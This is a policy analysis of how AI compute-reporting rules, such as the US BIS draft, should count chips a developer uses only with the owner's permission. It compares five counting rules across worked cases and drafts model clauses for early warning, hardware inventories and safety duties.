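When a parent company lends compute to a laboratory in its own group, it may not send a bill, and the government would then lack the records that are hardest to falsify. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape the rules by describing its use of compute as internal. A parent's scheduling software usually records which jobs ran on which chips, so a rule could require the parent to keep those records as if the laboratory were an outside customer.

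The affiliate test depends on control, so it misses some close relationships. A cloud company might own a minority stake in a laboratory and supply nearly all of its chips without controlling it. Two independent laboratories might also train a model together, each contributing 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the accounting principles of Casper, Bailey and Schreier, a developer counts compute it obtains through partnerships, so each laboratory's total would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Treating formal partners as one developer would produce the same total but only one report.

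The word "partner" would need a narrow definition, because companies often use it for an ordinary supplier or customer. If supplying chips were enough, a cloud company that served three competing laboratories might be counted as a single developer with all of them. A better test is whether the companies share decisions about the model or rights to it. A chip owner that only releases chips at its discretion would not be a partner, but one that receives a share of the model and helps design it would be. The partners could choose one of them to file the report, and all of them would be liable if it failed to.

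## Should discretionary access count?

Operations that a developer runs on borrowed chips already count toward a training-run threshold. Cluster thresholds depend instead on how much hardware someone has. A legislator who revived one would have to decide whether a developer's capacity includes chips it has only with the owner's permission, and whether to count chips the owner hasn't released yet.

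Nobody seems to have published an answer to this exact question. Law firms told clients that the BIS draft would bind AI developers and whoever owns or runs the hardware. Mayer Brown (2024) referred to "computing providers", and Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession* referred to "developers and owners". These descriptions don't obviously cover a customer that only uses a cluster.

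Two nonprofits came closer. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute's comment on the draft, called compute providers "in many cases, inherently inseparable from developers". It proposed that American customers using substantial cloud resources prove their identity and describe what they intend to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) wanted cluster reports to include information about customers that buy significant amounts of compute, even those below the reporting threshold. Either proposal could give a government the names of developers with discretionary access, but neither would add the owner's chips to the developer's total.

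### The argument for leaving it out

The argument for exclusion has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A cluster threshold should identify those who are able to carry out a large training run.
2. To be able to carry out a run, someone must have the power to decide that it happens.
3. A developer with discretionary access lacks that power, because the owner may refuse.
4. So the owner's chips shouldn't count toward the developer's capacity.

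The opening premise is only partly true of the BIS draft, which was also meant to produce an inventory of machines. The conclusion holds for an inventory without any theory of ability, because one person has to report each machine and the owner is the natural choice.

If the aim is to find those able to train a frontier model, the claim that ability requires the power to decide is weak. Suppose a bank's safe opens only with two keys, held by different employees. Neither can decide alone to open it, but a detective listing the people able to open it would want both names. Training on borrowed chips is similar, because the owner has the chips and the developer has the code, data and researchers. If ability required the power to decide alone, an owner without researchers wouldn't count as able to train either, and neither party would be listed until they had finished a frontier model together.

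A defender of exclusion could argue more narrowly that a developer is able to carry out a run only if it has an enforceable right to the chips. That seems reasonable when the owner is unpredictable, but much less so when the owner always agrees. Suppose a developer has asked for chips every month for two years and the owner has agreed all 24 times. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate a chance from past results, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, which puts the chance of another yes at 25/26, or about 96%. The developer could well be less likely to get chips under a firm contract for a data centre that is still under construction.

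In everyday speech, this developer is able to train on the cluster. Similarly, a commuter whose neighbour drives her to work every morning is able to get there by car, even though the neighbour is free to stop at any time.

The 96% figure depends on the next request being like the earlier ones. If the owner has agreed 24 times to release 40,000 chips, that is weak evidence that it would agree to a first request for all 200,000. A record from a year of low demand also tells us little about what the owner will do when its own products need the chips. The record is therefore a reason to count as many chips as the owner has granted before, and perhaps a few more, but not the whole cluster.

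The claim that the developer lacks the power to decide is true only of chips the owner has not yet released. In the worked case, the developer alone decides what its 40,000 released chips compute, and it can start a training run without asking anyone. The owner can stop the run later, but the run will already have started. The argument therefore excludes at most the 160,000 unreleased chips.

I think the better argument for exclusion is a more practical one. The owner already has to report the cluster, and under the BIS draft the developer has to report any large run it plans within six months. Counting discretionary capacity too would add only developers that could train a very large model but have no plans to. Identifying them would be useful but hardly urgent. The gain would be larger under a law with a cluster threshold but no duty to report plans.

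### The argument for counting it

The case for counting discretionary access starts from the purpose of reports. If they exist to give a government early warning, they should cover the ways large runs come about, and the worked case shows that discretionary access is one of them. Leaving it out would also let companies avoid reporting through how they draft a contract. A further argument is that reporting is a small burden, so it is better to ask for too many reports than too few.

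Early warning was one purpose of the BIS draft. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* told clients that the reports would give the government advance notice of activities it might want to keep from China. Discretionary access makes such notice harder to give, because the developer may not know a run is possible until the owner agrees.

Suppose that on 15 April, when a quarterly notice is due, the developer in the worked case does not expect to get the owner's 40,000 chips, but the owner releases them the next morning. The run passes the threshold of 10^26 operations around 11 July. The next notice is due on 15 July, about four days later, so BIS gets no advance warning. MIRI proposed requiring a company that unexpectedly decides to train above the threshold to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week. BIS would then hear of this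 run around 23 April, about 11 weeks before it passed the threshold. MIRI also thought that prompt notices would remove an incentive to start risky runs just after a report.

The worry that developers will use contracts to avoid counting compute is also justified, but mainly when the developer and the compute's owner already have close ties. They can turn firm access into discretionary access by adding one sentence that lets the owner refuse any request. A developer about to spend $100 million on a run would take a large risk by accepting that sentence from a stranger, but little risk if the owner is its parent company or a close partner that it trusts not to use the power. An anti-evasion rule like the one in American securities law would therefore matter most for companies with such ties.

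*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a licensing system for frontier AI, describes unreported training as perhaps the least concerning of the obvious ways to evade such a system, partly because few data centres can train frontier models and those few already had to report their locations. An inspector who knows where the clusters are can ask who is using them, regardless of the contract terms. But that reporting duty came from the executive order that Trump revoked, so this reassurance now depends on legislators restoring it.

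### The ordinary cloud account

Anyone with an ordinary cloud account has discretionary access to a very large cluster. A student with a credit card can ask for machines, and the cloud company may agree or refuse. If the student's capacity included everything the company might release, the student would have to report 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

A rule that counted discretionary access would cover a large part of the AI field. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that most AI development uses rented chips accessed remotely. Covering all those customers would defeat one of the main purposes of a threshold, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes as sparing small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*,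 likewise want a threshold that imposes as little as possible on developers outside frontier AI.

This seems to me a decisive objection to counting everything an owner might release.

The argument is much weaker against counting only the compute the owner is likely to release. The student won't get the 101,000 chips needed to reach the cluster threshold and couldn't pay for them. Even at a dollar per chip-hour, they would cost about $2.4 million a day. Neither the student nor the sole customer of a dedicated site has a right to any chips, but they differ in how many they can expect to get.

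### What a report costs

BIS estimated that its rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies were over the thresholds, the most BIS expected, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours per quarterly report.

The companies' trade associations disputed this. CCIA wrote that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed its members and also found the estimate too low, because the reports would need many technical experts and lawyers. SIIA reported that its members' experience also suggested the estimate was too low, and it worried about the burden on start-ups. None of the three offered its own figure. The Center for AI Policy, however, agreed in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that compliance costs were minimal compared with the cost of developing large models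 or running clusters.

Both sides could be right. If BIS underestimated the hours by a factor of ten, each company would need 3,330 hours a year. At $200 an hour, the reports would cost each company about $670,000 a year. That is ten times what BIS's figure implies, but less than 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

However, the comparison with a training run works only for companies that train models. A company that could obtain chips but hasn't done so has no training budget. BIS's total is also low because it expected so few companies to report. If a million people with cloud accounts each spent an hour on a form, they would spend 200 times the total hours BIS estimated, and the government would then have to read the forms. SIIA feared that even the original draft might produce so much data that the information would lose value.

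Open-source projects would have particular trouble counting discretionary access. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* pointed out that contributors often work informally and across borders, and that it can be unclear who owns or possesses the model. That objection was about model weights, but borrowed chips raise the same difficulty. If several companies donate spare compute to a project and may stop at any time, perhaps nobody in the project can forecast the next donation.

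The industry groups wanted to cut the cost by reporting only once or twice a year. That is a poor way to save money when access is discretionary, because the run in the worked case could begin and end between two half-yearly reports. CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions, and a run on the whole cluster could pass 10^26 operations well before either deadline.

Another of CCIA's suggestions would do less harm. It would let a company that has already reported an activity confirm that it is continuing, without filing the details again. This would suit discretionary access well if combined with MIRI's prompt notices. A developer would report promptly when its access changed substantially and otherwise send a brief confirmation each quarter.

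### Five rules and five cases

A legislator could choose among at least five rules for deciding which chips count toward a user's total:

- Ownership or possession counts chips that the user owns or possesses exclusively, as a tenant possesses a flat.
- Firm entitlement counts chips that the user can demand under its contract.
- Control counts chips over whose use the user has the final say.
- Actual use counts the average number of chips in use over any 30 days.
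- Actual use plus foreseeable grants also looks ahead. It counts the highest 30-day average that the user has reached or can reasonably foresee reaching in the next six months, whether or not it has a right to the chips.

The table applies these rules to five users of clusters with 200,000 H100-class chips. The first is the developer in the worked case. The holder of an ordinary cloud account rents eight chips by the hour. The sole customer of a dedicated site has used all 200,000 chips for two years, but the owner may refuse it at any time. The laboratory is a subsidiary that uses 50,000 of its parent's chips. Its parent has told it to expect 150,000 from next month but may change its mind. The spot user usually has 30,000 interruptible chips and once had 105,000 for a quiet weekend.

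Each cell gives the number of chips that count for the user, and about 101,000 are enough to pass the cluster threshold. A question mark means the figure is open to dispute.

| Rule | Worked case | Ordinary account | Sole customer | Laboratory | Spot user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership or possession | 0 | 0 | 200,000? | 0? | 0 |
| Firm entitlement | 0 | 0? | 0 | 0? | 0 |
| Control | 0? | 0 | 0? | 0? | 0 |
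| Actual use | 40,000 | 8 | 200,000 | 50,000? | 35,000? |
| Actual use plus foreseeable grants | 40,000? | 8 | 200,000 | 150,000? | 35,000? |

In the worked case, the table assigns control of the chips to the owner because the owner can take them back. A rule based only on who directs the chips day to day would count 40,000 chips for the developer, which is still below the threshold.

The figure for foreseeable grants in the worked case could rise, although nothing in the facts suggests that the owner will release more than 40,000 chips. If the owner wrote that 120,000 would be free next quarter, and the developer planned to use them all, the developer would have to count them and would exceed the threshold. A developer that had no use for the extra chips wouldn't count them, because the rule concerns expected use.

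Under firm entitlement, a customer with an ordinary account counts its eight chips only if the contract lets it keep them for as long as it pays, though counting them or not makes no practical difference.

Whether the sole customer possesses the cluster depends on whether it can keep others out. It controls the cluster, and all 200,000 chips count, only if the owner's staff approve every request it makes.

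All the laboratory's figures are disputed because the table treats the laboratory separately from its parent. If the law counts a corporate group as one entity, the group owns, controls and is entitled to the whole cluster, so it is over the threshold under the first three rules. Under the two rules about use, the group must also count whatever the parent runs on the other chips.

The spot user has 35,000 chips on average over a month that includes the busy weekend. A rule that counted its peak instead would put it over the threshold because of two days' work. At 34% utilisation, that weekend would yield about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of a 10^26 run. A 30-day average gives such peaks little weight, but it still captures any developer that finishes a 10^26 run within the month, since that takes about 115,000 chips on average. Even if the user expects another busy weekend, its average doesn't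 change much.

The firm entitlement test is the worst of the options. It misses the sole customer, which has trained on the cluster for two years, and it misses the laboratory unless the law counts the group as a whole. The control test also misses the sole customer unless a regulator can show that the owner has no real discretion.

Counting compute by actual use would cover the sole customer without any argument about rights, but idle chips would count toward nobody's total, so an owner that switched off its whole cluster would have nothing to report. The rule would also respond slowly. If a developer suddenly began to use all 200,000 chips, its 30-day average would take about 15 days to cross the threshold. By then its run would have performed 8.8 × 10^25 operations and would be two days from passing 10^26.

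Also counting foreseeable grants removes the delay but makes the rule somewhat vaguer, because two honest developers with the same record could make different forecasts. The owner usually knows more than either of them, and the forecasting teams the U.S. Chamber of Commerce mentioned may already make the estimate a developer would need. A rule could reduce guesswork by tying foreseeability to what the owner has granted before or has said it expects to grant.

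### A model clause for each purpose

No single rule is best for every purpose. A rule meant to give early warning should count actual use plus foreseeable grants of access, while an inventory of hardware should count compute by ownership. Safety duties should fall on whoever controls the compute. The three clauses below were drafted for this report and don't come from any law or published proposal.

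For early warning:

> A person must notify the regulator within seven days after it can reasonably foresee using AI chips with an average combined peak speed above 10^20 operations per second over any 30 days in the next six months. This applies regardless of who owns the chips or whether the person has a right to use them. Use is reasonably foreseeable if the person intends it and the owner has granted that many chips before or has indicated that it will.

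The sole customer would have to give notice under this clause. The laboratory would have seven days to give notice after its parent's message about the 150,000 chips. The student and the developer in the worked case wouldn't have to do anything under the clause, though the developer's run would be assessed under the training-run threshold.

A developer could evade the clause by never using more than 100,000 chips, whose combined peak is 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 34% utilisation, those chips would still pass 10^26 operations in about 34 days. Lowering the threshold would only change the number of chips at which developers stop. The better protection is a separate duty to report planned training runs, as in the BIS draft, together with MIRI's prompt notice for unplanned runs.

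For an inventory of hardware:

> The owner of a computing cluster whose peak speed exceeded 10^20 operations per second at any time in a quarter must report its location, the number and type of its chips, and the name of each customer that used more than 5% of its capacity. If several people own the chips, they must file one joint report.

In the worked case, the owner would report all 200,000 chips once and name the developer, which used a fifth of them. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that ordinary billing should supply the customer figures. Lu warns that compute providers may count as government agents if they have no purpose of their own for monitoring customers' data. Billing is such a purpose, so relying on it may also avoid this constitutional problem.

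Naming customers could still be a problem under the Stored Communications Act, an American law that limits what companies may disclose about their customers' data. BSA, a software trade association, cited that law in objecting to the 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers. Legislators should expressly allow owners to make the report.

MIRI would go further and have owners report how much of each cluster they use for training and how much for inference. It admits that owners would then have to know what their customers are doing. The i2Coalition, an industry group, asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that cloud companies be allowed to rely on customers' certifications about AI models. That seems acceptable as long as owners can't rely on a certification that their own billing records contradict. The draft clause leaves the matter out because a count of hardware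 doesn't depend on how the hardware is used.

An owner could evade this clause by dividing its network. If it joined two groups of 100,000 chips by a link slightly too slow to meet BIS's definition of a cluster, it would have two clusters, each just below the threshold, and a developer could still borrow both. Chaudhry's proposals for a chip registry would make this easier to spot because they include reports from chip-makers on large purchases. A regulator that saw one company buy 200,000 chips could ask why it had no cluster to report.

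For safety duties:

> If a training run uses more than 10^26 operations, whoever directs it must test the model and protect its weights. Whoever can cut off the chips must secure the site, be able to stop the run, and give the party directing it the information that party needs to meet its duties.

This clause divides the work according to what each party can do. In the worked case, only the developer can test the model, and only the owner can lock the building. The last part requires the owner to help the developer even if their contract doesn't.

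Being able to stop a run takes preparation. MIRI recalls a fire at a French data centre where it took three hours to turn off the electricity because the site had no universal cut-off. MIRI wanted BIS to ask cluster operators where and how they could shut down, and who had the authority to order it. Only someone with control over the site can answer these questions, even if a single customer has used every chip there for years.

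A developer could evade the clause by setting up a company with no assets, letting it direct the training on paper, and taking the weights when the run ended. The new company would owe the duties but have nothing to lose by neglecting them. A regulator could ask who really gave the instructions, as the English courts did with Skurikhin's foundation, but it would be simpler to make anyone who receives the weights from a related company take on the duties too.
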